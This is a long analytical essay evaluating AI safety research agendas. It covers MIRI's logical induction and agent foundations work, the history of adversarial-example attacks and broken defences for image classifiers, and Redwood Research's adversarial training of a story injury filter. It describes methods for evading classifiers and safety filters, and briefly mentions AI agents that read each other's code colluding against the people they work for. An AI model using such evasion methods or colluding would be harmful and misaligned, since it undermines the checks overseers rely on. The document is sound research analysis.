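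A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover.

The definition implies that the price of every statement eventually settles down. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, making 20 cents on each swing and never risking more than 40. Its profits would grow without limit, which the definition rules out.

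Similarly, suppose the reasoner kept pricing the statement "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as n grew. A trader who sold these shares would pay out $1 on about a tenth of them and make 20 cents per share on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless the digits can be predicted quickly. The reasoner doesn't need a built-in rule about frequencies, because it would lose money by ignoring them.

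To build a logical inductor, one first needs prices that a single trader can't beat. The algorithm raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy, lowers the price of whatever the trader wants to sell, and looks for prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged:

V(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ)))

Here V(φ) is the price of φ, and T(φ) is the number of shares the trader would buy at these prices, negative if the trader would sell. If the trader is buying φ when this equation holds, the price must be $1, so the share can't pay more than it cost. If the trader is selling, the price must be $0, so the sale brings in nothing.

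Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the trader's orders change continuously with the price. A trader who bought below 50 cents and abruptly switched to selling at 50 might leave no such price, so the definition excludes such traders. A computer can only approximate these prices, but the algorithm keeps the trader's gain on day n below 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which adds up to less than $1 in total.

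The algorithm then lists all efficient traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their trades into one "supertrader", giving less weight to traders further down the list. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the supertrader could too, so prices that the supertrader can't exploit are safe from all of them.

### What a builder of AI gets from it

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. For example, the reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its later beliefs more than its current ones. At least one of the other five properties is incompatible with these twelve. Lakatos worried that mathematical programmes end up solving only problems of their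 own making, so it is a point in the agenda's favour that philosophers had been asking for something like this since well before MIRI existed.

The result is much less useful to someone building an AI system. The guarantees concern the long run, and changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the definition is met. A logical inductor could therefore give absurd answers for the first million days. The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and has no mechanism for choosing which questions to devote them to. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

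The theorem also does not give a developer a way to inspect a neural network or choose its aims. At most, it gives a standard to compare a system's reasoning with. Soares agreed that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and said they were not supposed to. He was excited that somebody could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier.

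### The assessments of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy reviewed this research in 2016, while most of it was still new. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. The review involved four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then spent a day discussing what they had read.

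Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI's progress had been limited, and compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. One exception was a paper on a theorem prover that can reason about itself, which its reviewer found technically impressive. Open Philanthropy's advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

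The review said less about logical induction than one might expect, given that MIRI considered it more impressive than its older results. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked the reviewers to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, from a presentation. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they lacked time for enough discussion. The prediction was correct, but that does not show that the work was good, because MIRI expected the same reviews either way.

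Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It was uncertain about its assessment, partly because so few people were qualified to make one. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, was also the most optimistic.

In 2017 Dewey published a personal assessment of highly reliable agent design. Dewey gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity and little other alignment research took place. Allowing for other research lowered this to about 10%. Both figures assume that the agenda matures, so its overall chance of success is lower. For example, if it had a 30% chance of maturing, the 10% figure would imply a 3% overall chance of success.

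Dewey gave three main reasons. First, nobody seemed to have used a complete theory of ideal reasoning to fix or design a real AI system. The closest precedent, a mathematical model of an ideal agent called AIXI, had inspired some researchers but had not been applicable in practice. Second, few AI researchers championed the work, even among those who took the risks of AI seriously. Third, training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of seemed more promising. Dewey was right about the direction of the field, as developers have since trained their leading models largely on human writing and feedback. But their methods for aligning those models are still imperfect, so it isn't clear that this approach is enough.

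Dewey also saw reasons to doubt this assessment. Dewey thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance even though philosophers had shown little interest in it, so a lack of advocates could be misleading. Dewey also wrote that it would be a mistake to put the chance that MIRI's view was closer to the truth at only 1%. Because few others would fund or do the research, Dewey wanted it to continue at about its current size, but was ambivalent about funding its growth.

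Soares replied that early design choices can cause trouble for decades. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C language chose to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice remains a major source of security flaws. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, and he cited Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful basic theory.

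Dewey then asked for an example or two of failures that the research would help prevent. MIRI answered that individual open problems usually don't correspond to individual failures in a simple way, and that a better understanding should help with many failures at once. This may well be true of basic science, but it also means that nobody could name a particular failure whose prevention or persistence would have tested the agenda.

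Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it now found the case much more robust that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Anyone who cites the 2016 review as the informed opinion of the time should therefore also cite the 2017 grant.

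### The undisclosed research

By then MIRI had begun its second programme, which Soares described only in outline. The researchers wanted new foundations for optimisation, the search for good solutions, as an alternative to the gradient descent that trains neural networks. They hoped systems built on these foundations would be easier to understand and align from the start. Much of the work was writing software to test their intuitions, often in the programming language Haskell.

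In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most new results internal unless there was a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that an advance in understanding might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could predict which ideas would. He also thought outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas. Researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less scientific feedback and more difficulty raising money, because donors would see less of the work.

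Soares was optimistic about the programme itself. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and some of his colleagues hoped it would lead to a way to tackle the whole list of basic alignment problems. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 for MIRI over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. By December 2019 MIRI was reporting steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

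A year later, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", which is the part people remember. He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was poor implementation, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the underlying theory. They stopped partly because progress was too slow given how soon they expected advanced AI. Soares and many others still had some hope for the theory, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue the work.

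Soares was speaking of the non-public research he had been most excited about. The same update praised two pieces of published agent foundations work, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames are a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world, and infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside all of one's hypotheses. The update also reported that a journal had published a revised version of Kosoy's work on optimal estimators. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had given an early draft of that work very mixed reviews in 2016.

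So it is a mistake to cite "largely failed" as MIRI's verdict on logical induction or on agent foundations in general. The mistake is common if the LessWrong commenter mentioned earlier is right that many people took MIRI's admission of defeat to mean that every such approach was doomed. But the two programmes were not entirely separate. Soares had called the new work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, and told readers that if logical inductors did not excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. If the new work failed because of a flaw in the underlying theory, that flaw might affect some of the published work too.

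### What outsiders can learn from a private failure

An outsider without the technical details can learn very little about whether the theory was wrong, because work this ambitious would probably have failed even if the theory was sound. Someone who could read the code and notes might be able to rule out poor implementation, and would then learn far more.

Other researchers can't easily avoid repeating MIRI's work either. They know that MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent for about three years without finding one, but they don't know which versions it tried, so a team with a similar idea can't tell whether it is new. Secrecy has this drawback even if the ideas were too dangerous to publish, and if they were simply wrong, keeping them secret had no benefit.

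The public record is better evidence about the people at MIRI than about their theory. In 2018 nobody there expected to abandon the research soon, but two years later MIRI's leaders had mostly given up on it. That misjudgment is a reason to discount similar enthusiasm about research that outsiders cannot examine, though one case does not show that they were overconfident in general. MIRI also stopped the programme publicly when it could have let it fade away.

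### The 2024 change of strategy and the researchers who left

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for more promising plans and supported both older programmes on a smaller scale. Early in 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The public's response to ChatGPT and to warnings about AI had also given them more hope that governments would act. At least one staff member disagreed, arguing that MIRI could still contribute most through research.

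MIRI (2024) announced in June that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. The announcement also praised the team's "stellar work". In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a MIRI staff member explained that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member personally considered its existence net-positive. Someone who believes too little time remains for a slow approach can consistently think it was worth starting ten years earlier.

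The team planned to continue as independent researchers, but money was short. When Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet secured funding. Supporters set up a network called AFFINE to raise money for several former members, but it received only relatively small amounts. Some people who had left MIRI earlier did better. Evan Hubinger went to Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on the undisclosed research, now leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

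Hubinger's career also shows how the agenda influenced work on neural networks. In 2018, MIRI listed a forthcoming paper by Hubinger, Garrabrant and others on "the inner alignment problem" as part of its agent foundations work. The paper appeared in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization* and is about what happens if training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own. Deep learning researchers still use its terms. It is probably a better example of what Soares meant by deconfusion than logical induction is, since it gave people a clearer way to state a worry about systems they were actually building.

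*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, still presents the older results on FairBot and logical induction as active research topics, and connects them. FairBot either finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor could assign a probability to cooperation and update it as the search for a proof continues. The survey also warns that AI agents able to read each other's code might collude against the people they work for, and describes nearly all of this area as unexplored.

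Another recent paper, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), applies a related idea to language models and cites *Logical Induction*. It proposes a training objective based on bounded Dutch books (a Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the other side a loss). The idea of testing beliefs with such bets dates from the 1920s and 1930s, so the paper might well have been written without MIRI. Neither it nor the survey shows that agent foundations has made a deployed system safer, but both are evidence against the view that the work led nowhere.

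### The exchange under the 2025 fundraiser

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, prompted a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum to ask for a proper accounting, including which projects had failed but were justifiable given what MIRI knew at the time. That is almost the same as asking which projects were failed bets and which were part of a misdirected agenda.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee answering in a personal capacity, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. He described a "research push of 2020/2021" as "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. The push was an ambitious project involving many people, based on a speculative idea that might have been amazing.

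The dates are puzzling because MIRI's history describes a large research push from 2017 to 2020, which its leaders were already moving away from by the end of 2020, and mentions no new project on that scale in 2021 or 2022. Sabien most likely meant the undisclosed programme that began in 2017, and was perhaps remembering its last and largest phase, since MIRI's staff and spending peaked in 2020. But he did not name the project and could have meant something else.

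His answer is weak evidence that the bet was right. He gave it years later, knowing the outcome, and people's memories of their own expectations are unreliable. He also said that MIRI seems to be well calibrated when it estimates a project's chance of working out. The forecasts themselves would settle whether it is. MIRI has published some for its open research, and its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) explains that Garrabrant was taking over from Soares in predicting progress in each area. A similar list for the private programme, even with the technical content removed, would have been a better answer to the commenter than any recollection.

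The fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, or 56% of its target, which MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls the strongest result in its history. The money was mainly for communications and policy, so the total is little evidence of what donors thought of the earlier research.

### Applying the five tests

The published work was probably a reasonable bet when it began. Its chance of success was low by Dewey's estimate, and the large benefit of solving alignment isn't enough to justify it, since every other approach to alignment aimed at the same benefit. But there were few other approaches in 2013, and the agenda was cheap. MIRI's whole budget was still only about $2 million a year in 2016. Even in 2017, when Dewey thought better options existed, he wanted the research to continue. He was a well-informed sceptic, so his support suggests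 that at least one reasonable estimate of the agenda's value was not negative.

The strongest evidence against the agenda was the success of deep learning. Open Philanthropy's advisers identified this problem in 2016, well before language models made it obvious, and they deserve credit for giving a specific reason. But their strongest warning applied only if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years, which nobody could be sure of then. As that came to look more likely, the case for continuing the research weakened.

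MIRI did respond, though slowly. It announced a machine-learning agenda in 2016, made other research its main focus from 2017, stopped trying to expand the Agent Foundations team, and parted ways with the team in 2024. The last step arguably came several years late. If keeping the team was a mistake, it was a fairly minor one because the team was small.

It is harder to say whether MIRI chose the wrong problem or only the wrong method. Dewey mostly criticised the method, doubting that a theory of ideal reasoning would ever describe real systems. Open Philanthropy's advisers went further and doubted that solving the problems would matter much. Logical induction gives them some support, because it largely solved one of the problems but ten years later has had no visible effect on how anyone aligns AI. Soares could answer that nobody promised such an effect, but that defence would be more convincing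 if MIRI had said beforehand what other evidence would show that the field was less confused. There is little sign that the field ever put too many people into this work, and Open Philanthropy declined to pay for faster growth in 2016.

Outsiders can't estimate the undisclosed programme's expected value at the start, because MIRI published neither the idea nor its estimate of the odds of success. In 2018 they could see one serious objection, that replacing gradient descent would be extremely difficult while the rest of the field was rapidly improving it. Soares acknowledged that many ways of attempting this were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but thought his team's approach had a chance. Even in 2020, he could not tell whether the problem or the method was at fault.

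MIRI did best at updating its plans. Its leaders admitted disappointment after about two years and moved on after three, even though some of them still believed in the theory. The decision to expand is easier to question. In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff over the next two years, and Soares argued in 2018 that the new programme could make good use of many more engineers, though it had few concrete results at that point. A smaller team could have tested the idea first, but that would have taken longer, and Soares thought there was very little time.

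## Defending image classifiers against tiny changes to their inputs

Only a small team ever worked on MIRI's theoretical research. In the same years, far more researchers worked on a fault in neural networks that was easy to demonstrate and turned out to be very hard to fix.

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "dog" or "truck". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They found the change by searching for whatever raised the network's error the most. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different pictures, misclassify the picture. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

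Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation. Take a classifier that multiplies each of an image's n numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every number by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by

ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are all equally large, its typical effect is only ε × m × √n, which is about 55 times smaller for such an image. A classifier can therefore cope well with noise and still fail against an attacker. Neural networks are more complicated than this, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave similarly enough for the same thing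 to happen.

They also tried training the network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this reduced the share of adversarial examples that one kind of network misclassified from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left it at 86% or more.

### A precise version of the problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

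min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the network's weights, which training adjusts. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from S, the set of permitted changes. In the most common version, S contains every change that alters each colour value by at most ε. E is the average over all images.

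The maximum is the attacker's task, which is to find the permitted change that does the most damage to a given image. The minimum is the trainer's task, which is to find weights that keep the average damage low even though the attacker always picks the worst change. In practice, training alternates between the two:

1. Start from a random permitted change to the image.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small movement in each colour value.
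3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that has gone past the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then adjust the weights so that the network does better on the altered image.

If a network's loss stayed low under the worst change in S, the set of permitted changes, no permitted attack could succeed. But nobody can calculate that change exactly for a large network, so the guarantee depends on how well a search can find it. Mądry and colleagues checked their search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and it reached nearly the same loss every time. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of the images in CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They concluded that secure neural networks were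 within reach and invited others to attack theirs.

Limiting the size of the changes lets a computer grade a defence, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a small enough change and nobody has to relabel it. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, meaning that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers compare defences by their robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that Goodfellow and colleagues intended this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

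The formula precisely defines a rather artificial attacker. The attacker usually can't shift a whole picture sideways by one pixel, because that counts as a large change for most pictures even though it hardly affects how they look. The attacker also can't make obvious changes or create pictures from scratch.

### The broken defences

Adversarial training was difficult to use on large collections of images and tended to lower accuracy on ordinary ones, so researchers had reason to look for alternatives. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers had claimed they would resist an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard search, which follows the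 gradient, no longer found them.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.13 became 1100000000. These strings change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function. This gave only a rough direction for the attack, but it was good enough over many steps. When thermometer encoding was used without adversarial training, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

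Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training survived, still classifying 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The remaining defence, a variant of adversarial training, classified 15% correctly against changes half as large. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that Athalye and colleagues' paper and two earlier ones had shown to be weaker than reported.

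In 2019 several of the people involved published a guide to testing, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). It told designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to try as hard as possible to break the defence with attacks designed for it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the share of defences tested in this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

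Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. Most added no robustness. The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The sample was not random, since each defence had to illustrate a different idea, but the researchers chose all thirteen before attacking them and reported every result. If a fifth of such defences had really been as strong as reported, all thirteen would have failed only about 5% of the time.

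Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both studies, was more worried by how the defences failed than by how many did. He wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) that the newer defences failed in basically the same way as the earlier ones, often by making the gradient hard to follow, even though their designers had argued at length that they did not do this. He named three causes. Defences are difficult to test properly. There were too few qualified reviewers for the 50 to 100 defences that researchers submitted to each big conference. Designers also had little reason to look hard for a flaw, because if they found one they would have a negative result that nobody would publish.

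In the 2019 talk *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini proposed judging the field by how much it learned rather than how much robustness it gained. The defences broken between 2016 and 2018 did well by that standard, since each round of failures taught researchers something new about attacks. Most of the thirteen defences taught researchers little they had not known in 2018. This resembles what Lakatos called degeneration, though only in the search for alternatives to adversarial training.

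The same kind of error has continued since. One newer defence uses an image generator to clean a picture before classifying it. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes work from 2025 in which this defence collapsed once attackers calculated its gradients correctly. Carlini's talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* compares the field with cryptography. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attacker's chance of success rises from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 2⁻¹²⁷, whereas in machine learning a defence that stops half of all attacks counts as good.

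### Was it the wrong problem?

Poor testing is a flaw in method that better testing would fix. Gilmer and colleagues made a more serious criticism, which would apply even if every defence had worked as its designers said. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody can see, and did not find a convincing one.

The usual example of the threat was a stop sign with subtle markings that would cause a self-driving car to miss it. But an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. People who illegally stream boxing matches alter the video to get past automatic filters, but they crop it or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind visible changes. Spammers design their images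 from scratch, so they have no original image to stay close to.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, then the best defence under the standard rules, against an attacker who only had to keep the digit readable. When they altered the background pixels, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, usually within about six tries, and needed no information about the network. An even simpler attack would be to submit ordinary pictures until the classifier got one wrong. Many defences made this easier because they lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

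Companies seem to have had similar doubts. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but said the subject "looks futuristic".

Defenders of this research replied that since nobody could solve even the simplest form of the problem, researchers had to start there. Carlini and colleagues conceded in their 2019 guide that an attacker who can make only small changes is highly limited and does not match real threats very well. But they thought a network that fails against this attacker will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who can do more. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, wrote in a note he added to the first that research on small changes can be useful basic science even if it does not make any current system safer.

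Defending against small changes may well be necessary, but it is the right place to start only if the solution also helps with the harder problem. Most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best defences trained on the measure itself and did not seem to protect against other kinds of change. Talluri describes a later test of 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing.

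Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, explains that researchers studied attacks limited to tiny changes because these are harder, so anyone who can carry them out can carry out easier ones too. This is a good reason to limit an attack, but the same limit makes defending easier. Carlini regrets that his well-known 2017 paper on attacks did not say that other kinds of change matter too.

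The case for this research is stronger when it does not depend on security. Suppose a system fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search for the worst input might find it. Carlini and colleagues gave this as a separate reason to study adversarial examples, one that applies even without a real attacker. A similar concern about rare failures motivated Redwood Research's adversarial training of a text model.

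### What the work produced

By 2021 researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) set up a public ranking to settle this. The ranking tests every network with the same four attacks, one after another, and accepts results from outsiders who find a stronger attack. It excludes networks that have no usable gradient, behave randomly, or run a search while classifying, because these features had often made weak defences look strong. The first version included more than 120 evaluations, and almost every network had lower accuracy under attack than its designers had reported.

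The ranking shows slow but real progress. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% in 2017. A 2019 network that RobustBench uses as an example in its software guide reaches 59.5%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 networks for the same problem, none newer than 2024, and the best reaches 75.28%. The tests have become stricter since 2017, so the true gain is probably somewhat larger than these figures show, though part of it comes from extra training data. Robust accuracy rose by almost seven percentage points a year until 2019, but by only about three a year from then to 2024. Changes too small to matter to a person can still make the best network misclassify about a quarter of the pictures.

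Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy robust networks lose on unaltered pictures. The most robust network classifies 93.6% of these correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary one. If an ordinary classifier gets every attacked picture wrong and all mistakes are equally bad, the robust network is the better choice only when attackers supply more than about 7% of the pictures, which few systems are likely to face. The threshold is much lower if a mistake under attack is far more harmful than an ordinary one. The loss of accuracy is larger when there are more classes to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ten most robust networks average 21 points below the best ordinary one.

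An attack can show that a network is weaker than its designers thought, but a failed attack does not prove that it is strong. Some researchers therefore developed certified defences, which come with a proof that no permitted change can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues, the classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, the answer stays the same for every change of total length below

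σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed length is about 0.64. These proofs concern the same artificial attacker, and Croce and colleagues note that they often greatly understate how robust a network is. Talluri also reports that researchers found bugs in three established programs for checking such guarantees. Even so, a sound proof ends the cycle of defence and attack for the changes it covers.

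The research also changed how people think about what classifiers learn. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that pictures contain patterns that help predict the right label but that people can't see and tiny changes can destroy. They altered pictures slightly so that a classifier mislabeled them, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. To a person, the labels looked wrong, but the new network did well on ordinary pictures, so the invisible patterns must have contained real information about the classes. On this account, training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using these patterns, and adversarial examples are a natural result.

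Researchers still disagree about how useful these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are real features at all. But the experiment gave researchers a testable idea about why the fault exists, which they could use whether or not anyone fixed it.

### Do the lessons apply to language models?

Many of the same researchers now work on language models, which developers try to stop from giving harmful answers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, warn in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that another decade of work may produce little. They say that even the problem of tiny changes to images remains largely unsolved, and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

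With images, success had an exact definition, and a computer could search for the worst case. A harmful answer from a language model is much harder to define, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. People still find stronger attacks than automatic searches do, so a developer can't easily measure a model's worst-case performance. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

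Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the problems look harder because researchers have finally turned to real ones. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for more or less this in 2018, and people who attack language models are indeed not restricted to small changes. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real weakness is worthwhile even if nobody can define it exactly. For scientific understanding, though, they recommend narrow problems with exact rules, and give the small-change problem as a good example. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on these narrow problems, there is little hope of progress on broader ones.

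The advice on testing image defences applies to language models better than the defences themselves do. Rando and colleagues report that the designers of several language model defences overestimated them at first, as the designers of image defences had. They also distinguish between making attacks less likely to succeed and making a model safe in the worst case. Newer models may well be harder to attack, but most can still produce harmful answers under attack.

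### How the agenda does on the five tests

Starting the agenda was a good bet. In 2014 nobody knew why networks had this fault, developers were beginning to use them in cars and face recognition, and the first experiments needed few resources. Failure was also likely to produce something useful, since even a broken defence could show how networks go wrong.

There was evidence from the start that real attackers behave differently. Researchers had been studying how spammers get past filters since at least 2004, but many of the newcomers did not know this work. Carlini admits he had not read the early papers when he wrote his own, though he doubts reading them would have changed much. Gilmer and colleagues made the argument in full in July 2018, while the best defence was still unbroken under its own rules, so their criticism does not depend on hindsight. It counts against the claim that defences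 against small changes would make real systems secure, but much less against studying small changes to understand networks.

The field learned unevenly from its failures. Designers began to attack their own defences, and RobustBench made exaggerated results easier to spot. But twelve of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke date from 2019 or 2020, after Athalye and colleagues had explained the most common mistake. The designers of those twelve could have known better, so they are easier to blame than the designers of 2017, who were among the first to make that mistake.

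Hiding the gradient was a bad method, while adversarial training was a sound one that has improved for years without reaching its goal. The small-change problem was a reasonable first exercise. It became a poor target once researchers had evidence that solutions to it did not carry over, yet many continued to treat a higher score as greater security.

The clearest mistake was that too many people worked on new defences. With 50 to 100 submissions per conference and too few reviewers able to check them, another person testing existing defences was worth much more than another new defence, which was worth little. Carlini says of his own paper, one of the most cited in computer security, that someone else would have done it just as well. Conferences contributed heavily to the excess of new defences. By his account, they rejected good papers that defended against a narrower, clearly stated attacker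 and accepted papers that wrongly claimed to stop every attack.

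## Redwood Research's attempt to train away rare failures

In August 2021 Redwood Research, then a new non-profit, began trying to stop a language model that continued stories from ever describing an injury, whatever story people gave it. Researchers who defended image classifiers usually assumed that an attacker could make only tiny changes to an image, but Redwood's project set no such limit.

The injuries stood in for a catastrophe that a powerful AI system might cause even if it almost always behaved well. People can carefully check some of its outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions it may produce in use, so developers need a check that takes few resources to run and almost never misses a dangerous output. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, proposed the project.

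*Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) described the goal about seven weeks into the work. The team wanted the filter to be so good that nobody could find a story opening with a noticeable chance of producing an injury, and wanted people to like the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines. Shlegeris was unsure how many to aim for and suggested "enough nines that we had to do something novel and interesting to get there". Christiano spoke of something more like 10 to 30, where ten nines would allow one failure in ten billion. Once the team knew of no remaining failures, it planned to offer the public a bounty for finding one.

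### How the filter worked

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the system's two parts. A generator, trained on fan fiction, read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and had the generator produce another, up to 100 times.

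To count, an injury had to be new, happen to a living person or animal, and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted, but damage to robots and skeletons did not, and labellers had to ask how to treat vampires. The difficult cases often described injuries indirectly. The classifier missed an early example in which a character aimed a gun at a man and pulled the trigger, and the next sentence was "It had the effect that you'd expect."

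Redwood first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, then ran three rounds of attack:

1. Contractors wrote stories that contained an injury but got a low score from the classifier. They could see the score as they worked. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 rewrote these stories with new names and details. Redwood kept the versions that the classifier accepted and had people label them, which added 12,514 examples.
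3. Contractors edited stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary example for each new one, so that a better result could not come merely from having more data.

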